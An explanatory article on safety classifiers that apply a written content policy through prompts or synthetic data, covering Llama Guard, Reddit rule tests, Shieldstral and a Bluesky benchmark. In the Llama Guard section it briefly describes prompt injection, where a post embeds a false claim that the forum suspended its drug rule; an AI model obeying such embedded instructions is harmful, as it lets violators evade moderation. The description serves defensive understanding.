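# Safety classifiers that enforce a written content policy without labelled training examples

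## Classifying content by a written policy instead of labelled examples

A safety classifier is a program that judges whether a piece of content, such as a forum post or a chatbot's answer, breaks the rules in a written content policy. The policy says which content is prohibited, which is allowed and which exceptions apply. Online platforms use these classifiers to check what their users post, and AI companies use them to check the questions people ask chatbots and the chatbots' answers. For a long time, developers taught classifiers the rules indirectly, through thousands of examples that people had already judged. With language models, developers can instead give the policy itself to a model, or use a model to write training examples from it, without collecting any examples that people have judged under that policy.

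How well this works depends a good deal on the policy. Consider a discussion forum with the following rule about drugs:

> Do not post offers to buy, sell or trade controlled drugs. You may post accounts of your own drug use, questions about safety or treatment, news, and fiction.

Three posts arrive:

- "Selling my leftover oxycodone, message me." This violates the policy.
- "Can I drink while I'm taking the diazepam my doctor prescribed?" This is a safety question, and the policy allows it.
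- "How do I get rid of leftover pills?" This one is unclear. The writer probably wants to dispose of the pills safely, but people also "get rid of" things by selling them, and the policy has no rule for a post that could mean either.

All three posts are about drugs, but only one plainly breaks the rule, so a filter that checks only the topic will misclassify at least one of them.

### Building a classifier from labels

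*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline that became standard in the industry. Specialists write the policy and expand it into more detailed guidelines for reviewers, which settle borderline cases. Human annotators apply the guidelines to real content and label each item with a verdict, such as "violates" or "allowed". Engineers then train a model on the labelled items, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the verdicts. The result is a label-trained classifier. Its training verdicts are called target-policy labels because annotators made them on real examples under the policy the platform wants to enforce.

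OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that during this training "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy"; it has to infer the rule from what the violating examples have in common. If the forum's annotators had seen the phrase "leftover pills" only in sales posts, the classifier could learn to treat the phrase itself as a violation, even where the policy allows it.

The labelling step takes more work than the outline suggests. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at OpenAI did it. They started from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with short definitions, usually less detailed than a full policy. It had five main categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and finer subcategories, some of which covered acceptable material such as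 sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. The team sampled real traffic, choosing some items at random, some that the current model scored as likely violations, and some on which the model was least certain. In regular calibration sessions, they reviewed cases on which annotators and auditors had disagreed, then made the instructions more concrete.

Some labels were still wrong. To find them, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every item where the model and the label disagreed, then audited a random sample of the flagged items. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled every flagged item.

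### What a policy change costs

When the policy changes, much of this work has to be redone. *Case as Judge* (2026) distinguishes changes that add new labels, move the boundary of an existing label, or attach a different outcome to the same content. These require different amounts of work. If the forum extends its rule to nicotine vapes, annotators need examples of something nobody has labelled yet. If it decides that mentioning a street price counts as an offer, every old label near that boundary may be wrong, and someone has to find the affected posts before correcting them. If it only starts sending treatment questions to a volunteer, the old labels may just need to be renamed.

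Palla and colleagues call relabelling existing data after a guideline revision "often impractical". A platform that skips it trains its next classifier on data labelled under two different policies. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), of Meta AI, say in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that retraining for a policy change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and training, and that platforms maintain hundreds of policies. They offer this as background and report no timings. OpenAI claimed in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) that moderation with a language model cut the cycle from months to hours. This is also a company's own estimate, and OpenAI was promoting the method.

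Part of the delay comes from relying on large labelling teams, which are complicated to set up and slow to redirect under new rules, according to Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), who drew on their experience of running safety teams at OpenAI and Meta in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. The size of the datasets explains some of this. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes a training set of 50,000 videos sampled over six months from the short-video platform Kuaishou. Experienced moderators judged each video and then assigned the violating ones to categories. Small organisations may never label enough examples to train a classifier. Maddock et al. (2026) reported the same obstacle in *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models*, although they studied survey-style feedback and not moderation. Labelling enough training examples for a category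 took research teams at least as long as sorting all the responses by hand, and few teams did it.

Palla and colleagues point out that large labelled datasets have the advantage of redundancy, so one annotator's misreading of the guidelines tends to be outweighed by thousands of other verdicts. A model that works directly from a written policy lacks this protection, and a badly worded sentence can affect every verdict that depends on it.

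### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier often returns a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated likelihood of a violation. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. To find out how good the flags are, an evaluator compares them with reference labels, the verdicts that the evaluation treats as correct. Four measures recur:

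- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate.
- Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, or 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-violating items that the classifier wrongly flags.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT‑4o on harassment and measured 100% precision and 17% recall. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed about five out of six violations. Its F1 score was 30%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 58.5%.

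Prevalence, the share of all content that violates the policy, matters as much as the classifier does. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At such rates accuracy is close to useless, because a classifier that never flags anything would be right about self-harm 99.96% of the time. Suppose a million prompts arrive, 400 of which contain self-harm content, and a classifier can run at either of two thresholds. The recall and false-positive rates below are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

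| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Violations flagged | 360 | 280 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,996 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| F1 | 6.7% | 33.3% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier at the lower threshold flags about 28 harmless prompts for every real case. At the same threshold, it would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set in which half the items violate the policy. Precision and F1 from a balanced benchmark are therefore a poor guide to performance on a platform where violations are rare, unless they are corrected for prevalence. Ahmed and colleagues make this correction by weighting each test item according to its estimated frequency in real traffic.

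### From category names to policies

Using descriptions instead of labelled examples to classify text predates today's language models. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, called it "dataless classification". They argued that people can sort documents into "baseball" and "politics" without any training because they know what the words mean, whereas an ordinary classifier treats the category name as an arbitrary code. Their method represented the document and each category name as lists of Wikipedia articles, with each article weighted by how strongly the text's words were associated with it. It then chose the category whose list was closest to the document's.

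On ten two-way sorting problems built from newsgroup posts, the method reached 85.29% accuracy with no labels, against 71.71% for a simple classifier trained on ten labelled examples. On questions and answers from Yahoo!, it reached 88.62%, against 84.34%. When it also learned from unlabelled documents, it matched a classifier trained on 100 labels. Six years later, *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* (Song and Roth, 2014) reported results competitive with training on thousands of labels, also using unlabelled text.

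Chang and colleagues also worked out when a category name is accurate enough to classify documents. Their analysis assumes that each category has an ideal point, and that every document is closer to its own category's point than to any other by at least a margin γ. The category name approximates that point, missing it by some distance η. The nearest name is still the right one as long as η is no more than γ/2. A crude description is therefore enough when categories lie far apart, as most of the pairs in the experiments did (baseball and politics, Christianity and hockey). The method performed poorly on "Christianity" against "religion", and the researchers suspected that hard cases arise when a category has a very specific definition that differs from the common meaning of its name.

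Content policies consist largely of such definitions. The forum's three posts all lie close to the word "drugs", so distance from a topic name cannot separate an offer from a safety question. Later work moved towards descriptions that could express such distinctions. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, turned each label into a statement, such as "the people there need shelter", and had a language model judge whether the text implied it. This method could cover emotions and situations as well as topics. But Chu, Stratos and Gimpel (2020), in *Unsupervised Label Refinement Improves Dataless Text Classification*, found that dataless classifiers were still highly sensitive to the wording of the description.

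In *CLUES*, Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava (2022) used written rules rather than category names. They paid people to study 15 or 16 labelled rows of a table and write down how to classify them, for instance that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a pungent odour. Other people then classified new rows using only the written rules. The rule-writers scored 64% on average and their readers 55%. The gap suggests that people may leave out some of what they learn from examples when they write rules, which can lower scores even when people, not machines, apply those rules.

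Large language models could process whole documents of rules, including exceptions. OpenAI described using GPT‑4 for moderation in 2023. By March 2026, it was offering developers ready-made safety policies formatted as prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

### Two methods and a mixture

One way to use a written policy is policy-as-prompt, in which a developer gives a language model the policy text with each piece of content and asks for a judgement. The model can be a general-purpose one or a policy-conditioned classifier, which is trained to judge content under any policy it is given. A fixed-taxonomy classifier such as Google's ShieldGemma instead uses harm categories that its developers set during training. With policy-as-prompt, a forum can change a rule by editing the policy text, and the next verdict should follow the new version.

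Alternatively, developers can use the policy to generate training data. A language model writes synthetic posts, some that break the rules and some that follow them, and developers train a classifier on these posts in the usual way. Sometimes the language model is also given a longer list of written rules, which developers call a constitution. Markov and colleagues used an early form of this method when they had GPT‑3 write posts about self-harm because they could not find enough real ones to start from.

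A mixed method uses real content but replaces human annotators with a large model, which labels posts according to the written policy. A smaller, cheaper classifier then trains on those labels. Ahmed and colleagues trained on about 120,000 advertisements that a larger model had labelled as misleading or not, plus a small set labelled by people. This method saves hours of human labelling, but, as with synthetic data, a policy change still means building a new dataset and retraining.

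### What "without labels" can mean

A claim that a classifier works "without labels" can mean that it needed no labels for the target policy, that it was built without any human labels, or that its prompt contains no examples.

Most policy-conditioned classifiers can apply a policy without any examples labelled under it, but they learned to do so from labels made under other policies. For example, OpenAI trained its internal Safety Reasoner, which the openly available gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled on, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their classifier, CoPE, on examples that were each paired with a policy and a label. A GPT‑4-based tool produced most of the labels, and people reviewed the cases in which two wordings of the same policy had led to different verdicts.

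It also matters how different those other policies were. Drug sales were among the seven subjects in CoPE's training data, so the forum's rule would cover a subject the model was trained on, though its wording and exceptions would be new. A good result on that rule would be weaker evidence of how well the model would apply a policy on a subject outside its training data, such as cheating in video games.

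The term "zero-shot" is similarly ambiguous. In the stricter sense, a zero-shot classifier has had no training examples for the task or policy and gets none in the prompt. Yin and colleagues noted that most earlier studies used a looser definition, under which a model trains on labelled examples for some categories and new categories appear only in the test. Their stricter definition rules out labelled data for any of the categories, though their model had still been trained on other datasets to judge whether one statement follows from another.

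A system can depend on labels even if it needs no training for the policy. In one set-up from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the prompt contains ten labelled precedents for every prohibited category and ten safe posts for contrast. The distinction between a written policy and labelled examples is even less clear when the examples are part of the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote theirs in a standard format that ends with borderline cases. If the forum added "How do I get rid of leftover pills?" to its rule and marked it "allowed", it would have written one target-policy label.

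Training a classifier on synthetic violations can still require labels. Ahmed and colleagues report that a version of their classifier trained on no real violating advertisements came within 0.2% (relative) of the full version's F1 on violations. But the legitimate advertisements in its training set were real, and the method requires someone to have verified them as legitimate, which means judging them under the target policy. Testing the finished classifier also requires labels. In the process OpenAI described in 2023, policy experts labelled a small set of examples, and GPT‑4 then labelled the same set without seeing their answers.

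## Putting the policy in the model's prompt

With policy-as-prompt, the forum's developer does not have to train anything. A program inserts each new post into a fixed text that contains the drug rule and a request for a verdict. A language model continues the text, and the program acts on the first word or two of its output.

### One verdict from start to finish

Meta publishes a template of this kind in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard, its family of openly available safety classifiers. The opening instruction tells the model to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's for unsafe content. The forum has no chatbot, so its developer would choose the user's. Then comes a numbered list of prohibited categories, each with one list of things a message should not do and another of things it can do. The forum's rule could go in like this:

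> O1: Drug trade.
>
> Should not
> - Offer to buy, sell or trade controlled drugs.
>
> Can
> - Describe the writer's own drug use.
> - Ask about safety or treatment.
> - Share news or fiction about drugs.

The post follows, between lines that mark its start and end. The template closes with the output format. The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the violated categories. The correct answer is "unsafe" followed by "O1" for "Selling my leftover oxycodone, message me", and "safe" for the question about drinking while taking diazepam. The program reads the first line and either publishes the post or holds it back.

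To check a chatbot's answer, the developer changes the prompt slightly, naming the chatbot's role in the instruction and including the user's question. An answer such as "yes, two a day is fine" means little without the question.

This approach works only if the model answers in the required format. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) tried the task on the plain Llama 2 model from which they had built their classifier, and it produced only malformed answers. They also warn that Llama Guard may be open to prompt injection, in which the content being classified includes instructions to the model. Because the model receives the policy and the post as one text, a seller could add a line to the post claiming that the forum has suspended its drug rule.

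### From the next token to a score

"How do I get rid of leftover pills?" does not fit either answer well, and a one-word verdict hides that. The model's internal numbers carry more information. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. If *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* the logit of "safe" at the point where the answer begins, the two-token softmax turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

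score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u* − *s*)))

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a logit of 3.2 and "safe" a logit of 2.2 for the post about leftover pills. The gap is 1.0, and the score is 0.73. A gap of 0 would give a score of 0.5, and a gap of 3.0 would give 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the post, and a threshold of 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.2, would let it through. The forum could also send posts that score between the two thresholds to a volunteer. The score ranks posts by the weight the model gives "unsafe" relative to "safe", but the share of posts scoring 0.73 that break the rule may not be 73%.

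Inan and colleagues take Llama Guard's score from the probability of the first token, calculated over the model's whole vocabulary. The two-token version uses only the probabilities of the two answer words, so it always returns a number, even when the model was about to write something else. A developer who uses it with a general-purpose model should therefore check that the model normally answers with one of the two words.

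Some services do not reveal these probabilities. Inan and colleagues had to leave GPT‑4 out of their main comparison for that reason. A developer can ask such a model to write a rating instead, but the rating will be one of a few coarse levels rather than a continuous score.

### How Llama Guard learned to use a category list

Llama Guard was an early attempt to train a model specifically for this kind of prompt. Inan and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and in-house specialists sorted the messages and replies into six categories. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled items. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 user messages under criminal planning, 566 under controlled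 substances and only 89 under self-harm.

If every training prompt had listed the same six categories in the same order, the model could have memorised them and ignored the list. The researchers therefore varied it:

- They removed random categories that the example did not violate and left the correct answer as it was.
- They removed every category that the example did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe".
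- They shuffled the category numbers.

Removing the violated categories does the most to make the model rely on the list. If the drug category is missing, the correct answer for a message about dealing drugs becomes "safe", so the model has to follow the list it was given and not a general sense of what is harmful. These changes only affected which categories appeared, though. The paper describes no training examples in which a category kept its name while its rules changed, so it is unclear how well the model applies a new definition of a familiar category.

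The forum would need to replace Llama Guard's original drug category, which covers alcohol and tobacco as well as illegal drugs and prohibits helping people to use them, whereas the forum prohibits only trade. To do this, it replaces the text between the marker lines. In the zero-shot version, it supplies category names, with or without descriptions. In the few-shot version, it adds two to four examples for each category, including safe ones that resemble violations. The oxycodone advertisement and the diazepam question would make a good pair. The model's weights stay the same, but the few-shot examples are labelled under the forum's policy.

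### Results on OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat

Inan and colleagues tested the substitution on two public datasets that many later classifiers have used. One of them, OpenAI's moderation set, contains 1,680 examples that Markov and colleagues drew from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from text written by language models. The labels cover eight categories: the five main ones in OpenAI's taxonomy, plus sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

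*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 10,166 prompts that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four researchers did the labelling and found 7.10% of the prompts toxic. Some of these were jailbreaks, which wrap a toxic request in harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot into answering. To save work, the team accepted prompts as non-toxic without human review if they scored very low on Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments. In a trial, this shortcut would have missed one toxic prompt out of 48. Moderation tools of the time did poorly on the dataset, and OpenAI's found only 11.7% of the toxic prompts.

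The table below gives the area under the precision-recall curve. This summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall, so it does not depend on one threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that ranks items at random has a score about equal to the share of violating items in the set.

| | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own taxonomy | 0.837 | not reported |
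| Llama Guard, zero-shot with the dataset's taxonomy | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| Llama Guard, few-shot | 0.872 | not reported |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.787 | 0.532 |

These figures come from a small 2023 model and are now mainly of historical interest. Coming close to OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own test was notable at the time for a classifier trained under a different taxonomy, since OpenAI had trained its service on similar data. But switching to OpenAI's taxonomy helped very little. Llama Guard already scored 0.837 with its original categories. Describing OpenAI's categories raised that by 0.010, and adding examples raised it by a further 0.025. Most of the performance came from what the two taxonomies had in common. ToxicChat is an even weaker test of following a policy, because it has a single label for general toxicity and no detailed exceptions.

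### What later versions changed

Meta kept the basic design and widened what the classifier could handle. *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that the third version supports eight languages and covers some uses of tools, such as attempts to abuse a code interpreter. To reduce false positives, Meta added training data with harmless prompts and responses of a kind that language models tend to refuse. *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that judges text together with one or more images. Its 14 categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium, with one addition for code interpreters. They include defamation, elections and intellectual property, which the first version did not cover.

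The Llama Guard 4 edition of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* still lets developers rewrite the categories, but the default descriptions no longer list what a message can do. Most say only what AI models should not create, sometimes with examples. An operator who keeps the defaults is enforcing Meta's policy. For example, one default prohibits "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". That may suit a general chatbot, but on the forum it could catch a pharmacist's helpful reply to the diazepam question.

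### GPT‑3.5 and the rules of 95 Reddit communities

Llama Guard's tests used taxonomies that researchers had designed for classification, whereas Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, used rules that volunteer moderators had written for people. For each of 95 communities on Reddit, a site where each community sets its own rules, they gave GPT‑3.5 the community's description and a numbered list of its rules for comments, but no examples. For each comment, the model had to return a yes-or-no decision on removal, the rules broken, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation.

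For every community, the researchers sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that they had left up. They used the moderators' decisions as the reference labels. In the median community, GPT‑3.5 had an accuracy of 63.7%, a precision of 83% and a recall of 39.8%. Most of its errors (86.9%) were comments that moderators had removed but it would have kept.

Results varied widely around the medians. Accuracy was 81.5% in a community about films but 38.5% in one where experts answer science questions, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the science community, the model found only 11% of the removed comments. Kumar and colleagues point out that moderators of such communities often need much outside knowledge, and their prompt supplied only the single comment. In an adult community, by contrast, 68% of the errors were false positives, often because the model flagged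 sexual content that the community existed to share.

Some of the errors may reflect changes in the rules rather than the model's failure to follow them. The comments were several years old, but the researchers collected the rules through Reddit's current interface, so moderators may have applied earlier versions. The balanced samples also inflate the precision. If only one comment in twenty broke the rules, about 20% of the flags from a classifier with the median results would be correct, compared with 83% in the balanced samples.

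GPT‑3.5 is long out of date and its scores are little guide to current models, but the difference between two of its versions is still relevant. On the same prompts and comments, median recall fell from 63% with the March 2023 version to 40% with the June version, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. An operator who relies on a hosted model can therefore see enforcement change without editing the policy. By comparison, adding Reddit's general etiquette rules or asking the model to think step by step made little difference in the three communities where the researchers tried it.

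### Three ways to ask

Kumar and colleagues put all of a community's rules into one call. This lets the model account for how rules interact, for instance when an exception for fiction applies to several prohibitions, and identify the rules a comment breaks. However, a score read from the first token covers the whole policy, so the forum could not set a strict threshold for drug sales and a lenient one for insults.

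With one call per rule, the developer sends the same post with a different rule in the prompt each time. Each rule gets its own score and can have its own threshold. Inan and colleagues used this method to measure Llama Guard's performance on individual categories. One drawback is that shared exceptions have to be repeated in every prompt they affect. Another is that each extra call could wrongly flag a harmless post. If a forum had 20 rules and each call wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless posts, independently of the others, about 9.5% of harmless posts would get at least one flag.

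The developer can also replace each rule with a yes/no question about one concern, such as "Does this post offer to buy, sell or trade a controlled drug?" This works well for the forum's rule because the answer for a post about someone's own drug use is "no", so the question doesn't need to mention that exception. Longer rules are harder to compress. If a question doesn't account for an exception, it will produce wrong verdicts even if the model answers it perfectly. Deciding how much detail a policy needs is a separate problem.

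### Shieldstral's yes/no questions

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-billion-parameter classifier built around such questions. Its prompt has three fields: a general instruction that can set how strict to be, the question, and the content, which may be text, an image or both. The answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and a softmax over those two tokens gives the score.

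The question format let the team combine datasets with incompatible taxonomies, because almost any label can become the answer to a question. They assembled about 54.1 million training samples, 45.2 million of them from public text datasets. They also paired the same harmful text with questions about categories it did and did not violate, so that a model could not answer correctly just by detecting harm in general. For another 4.4 million samples, a language model rewrote safe texts so that they violated one category but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appeared with a question about the violated category, answered "yes", and a question about the related category, answered "no".

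To test whether Shieldstral could handle new categories, the team designed a separate taxonomy with 52 narrow categories in 12 broad groups. A language model wrote pairs of texts, one that fitted a category and one that fitted only a neighbouring category, and another language model checked them. In one pair, the category is deliberate physical harm. A text about an assault fits it, but a text about a kidnapping does not, because the taxonomy treats kidnapping as a separate category. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before answering, reached 94.1%.

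The test shows that a small model can separate closely related harms when the question changes. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles whole policies. The developers wrote the questions, used one fixed wording for each category, and relied on language models for both the texts and the reference labels. Ten of the 12 broad groups also had a counterpart in the training taxonomy, although none of the narrow categories matched exactly.

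A classifier can also get a high F1 on data like these by flagging everything. In a similar set that the team used during development, the base model answered "no" every time and was right about 37.8% of the items, so the other 62.2% must have been violations. Always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 77%. A version of Shieldstral trained only on public data scored lower, at 61.1%, because it missed more than half of the violations, though 90.8% of its flags were correct. Adding the rewritten texts raised F1 to 84.4%. The final model, which blends the weights of three versions, scored 88.7%.

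### What each way costs

The compute required depends mostly on how much text the model has to process and generate. Suppose a hypothetical forum has 20 rules of 100 tokens each, a typical post has 150 tokens, and the instruction and output format take another 100. A yes/no question takes 20 tokens.

| | Calls per post | Tokens read per post | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in one call | 1 | 2,250 | One for the whole policy |
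| One call per rule | 20 | 7,000 | One per rule |
| One yes/no question per concern | 20 | 5,400 | One per concern |

The separate calls use more tokens mainly because the model reads the post and the instruction 20 times. For a 1,500-token post, 20 yes/no questions would take 32,400 tokens, while the single call would take only 3,600. But a forum with only three concerns could check the shorter post with 810 tokens. Separate calls can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

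Longer output costs more, since the model has to run again for each token it writes. A score takes only one token, but the decisions, ratings and explanations that Kumar and colleagues requested take many more. One run over their roughly 95,000 comments cost more than $200, or about a fifth of a cent per comment, and the expense kept the team from trying every prompt variant on every community. Written reasoning lengthens the output further, and Calvi and colleagues cite avoiding it as the main practical advantage of Shieldstral, which answers in one token, over gpt-oss-safeguard.

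A different kind of model, *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), avoids both the repeated reading and the text generation. It puts the names of all the labels in front of the content and scores every label in a single pass. It has only 0.3 billion parameters, and its reported throughput is up to 16 times that of larger classifiers that write their answers, with up to 17 times lower latency. Users can choose which of the supported checks to run, including 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. However, the reported accuracy is for harm detection on standard benchmarks, which does not establish that the model could apply the forum's drug rule with its exceptions.

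## How the wording and detail of a policy change the verdicts

A volunteer who has moderated the forum for a year could apply its short drug rule without much trouble, because she knows what members tend to mean by "leftover pills" and can ask another moderator when she doesn't. Palla and colleagues describe how platforms traditionally refined a policy together with its reviewers, who tried it on invented scenarios and settled ambiguities by discussion. Reviewers remember what they agreed, even if nobody adds it to the policy. A language model has only the text in its prompt, so it has to guess at any agreement that was never written down.

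### Gaps that a reviewer fills in

The forum's rule has at least four gaps. It doesn't define "controlled drugs", and the legal list differs between countries. It has no exception for a pharmacy announcing that it takes back unused tablets, although that is literally an offer to acquire controlled drugs. Its parts can also conflict. If a news story reproduces a dealer's price list and phone number, the rule permits it as news and prohibits it as an offer. It also gives no guidance on the unclear post, "How do I get rid of leftover pills?"

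The forum could close the last gap by rewriting the prohibition and adding a tie-break:

> Users may not offer controlled drugs to other people or ask other people for them, whether for money, in trade or for free. They may ask how to store, stop taking or dispose of medicines. A post that could be either an offer or a disposal question counts as an offer if it names a price, proposes a swap or invites people to get in touch. Otherwise, it counts as a disposal question.

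The new rule allows the post about leftover pills because the post doesn't mention a price, propose a swap or invite contact. If it ended with "message me if you want them", it would be a violation. The new rule also covers giving pills away, which the original wording ("buy, sell or trade") arguably left out.

A verdict can be wrong even when the policy clearly determines it. A seller who writes vaguely enough will get through, which the forum has accepted in order to leave safety questions up. It could instead have removed vague posts by default or sent them all to a volunteer. The rewrite moves this decision from the reviewer to the policy writer. The forum would still have to check on real posts whether a particular model applies the tie-break correctly.

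### Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Two versions of a policy that mean the same thing can produce different verdicts, even when the policy has no obvious gaps. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 requests for playlists that users had typed on a music platform. The platform's moderators had labelled each request as harmless or as violating one category, such as hate, self-harm or sexual content. GPT‑4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received the category descriptions and had to choose one for each request.

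The researchers then rewrote the descriptions in five styles: one with only the punctuation changed, one with bullet points and sections, one concise, one verbose, and one in plain language meant for human annotators. The version with bullet points and sections had the highest average accuracy over five runs, and the verbose version had the lowest. Writing the policy in a data format such as XML or JSON, instead of plain text, also changed accuracy.

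The repunctuated and concise versions had almost identical accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but they did better on different categories and gave different answers for some of the same requests. When classifiers with equal overall scores disagree about individual cases, this is called predictive multiplicity. If the forum's developer tidied up the policy and checked only the overall accuracy, they could miss that the classifier had started removing some members' posts that it used to allow.

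Larger models were less sensitive to style. Among the most capable models tested, the plain-language and structured versions barely differed in average accuracy, but accuracy on hate was still about five points higher with the plain-language version. Some of the effect may come from small changes in meaning. For instance, the plain-language hate policy replaced "calling for" violence with "demanding" it. The evidence is narrow, since it comes from one dataset of playlist requests and mostly from one small model.

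In a separate test, the team started with one-line descriptions and gradually added facts and examples until they had full guidelines. Average accuracy rose as the text grew, though unevenly across categories. The earlier verbose version, which restated what was already there, had done worst, so the gains seem to come from the added information rather than the length.

Translating policies into prompts and sensitivity to format are the first two of five challenges that Palla and colleagues identify. The other three concern organisations, and the paper argues for them without testing them:

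- Policy writers may come to favour rules that models handle well over rules that suit the community. The paper compares this to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a standard broadcasting code made local stations' output more alike.
- Policy experts need to learn how models behave, while engineers who edit prompts end up making policy, often without training in it.
- When a verdict is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the policy's language, the model's reading of it or both. A platform must also decide which prompt edits are worth recording, given that a change of punctuation can alter verdicts.

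For the last problem, they recommend recording every prompt change and the reason for it, as programmers do with code. They also recommend testing a policy in several formats before relying on it. Disagreement between versions can help drafters find rules that need clarifying.

### Adding detail to Bluesky's policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tests the effect of detail on a larger scale. It introduces ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of them with images. Bluesky publishes both its posts and the labels that its moderation service attaches to them, so the researchers could compare models with a system in actual use. They collected four subsets of 1,000 posts each:

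- Random posts, drawn evenly from each month between March and December 2025. The researchers judged 2.7% of them unsafe.
- Moderated posts, which Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine categories such as nudity, threats and rudeness. They judged 83.7% unsafe.
- Near-moderated posts, which had no label but closely resembled the moderated ones. They judged 34.6% unsafe.
- Safe posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities. They judged none unsafe.

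Two team members independently labelled every post, using Bluesky's category definitions and a codebook they had developed in a pilot on 100 posts. A third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Most disputes were about rudeness, intolerance and threats. None of the labels came from professional moderators, and the team judged each post without the conversation around it.

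The team divided the policy into three parts, which it could include in the prompt or leave out:

| Part | Rules | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 11 | 242 | A short definition of each category |
| Rationale | 88 | 1,574 | Bluesky's community guidelines, including protected kinds of expression |
| Details | 78 | 1,198 | What each category covers, and exceptions |

Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the team reconstructed the details. For the categories Bluesky detects automatically, the team had Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier behind Bluesky's system. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, the team took phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

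With only the labels in the prompt, models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators had. Adding the details roughly halved flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale also reduced flagging for most models, but less consistently, and adding it to the details sometimes increased flagging slightly. A definition such as "rude or impolite content" covers much ordinary swearing, whereas the details exclude crude language aimed at a situation rather than a person. Part of the gain may come from overlap with the annotators' codebook, which, like the details, had rules for figurative violent language and political criticism.

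Few individual verdicts changed with the policy's level of detail. On the random posts, 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts and 96% of Qwen 3.5's were the same at every level. But when only about 25 posts in 1,000 are unsafe, wrongly flagging another 1% of posts adds ten false positives and lowers precision noticeably.

These results are for random posts, with the full policy in the prompt. Gemma and Qwen are openly available models that an operator can run on its own hardware.

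| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini and Gemma had the same recall, so Gemini's lead comes entirely from fewer false positives. The models clearly found more violations than Bluesky did, but the exact scores could change with just a few posts. The paper gives the share of unsafe random posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another, so recall depends on only 24 to 27 posts. Finding one more would raise it by about four percentage points. Bluesky's recall of 0.12 corresponds to about three posts.

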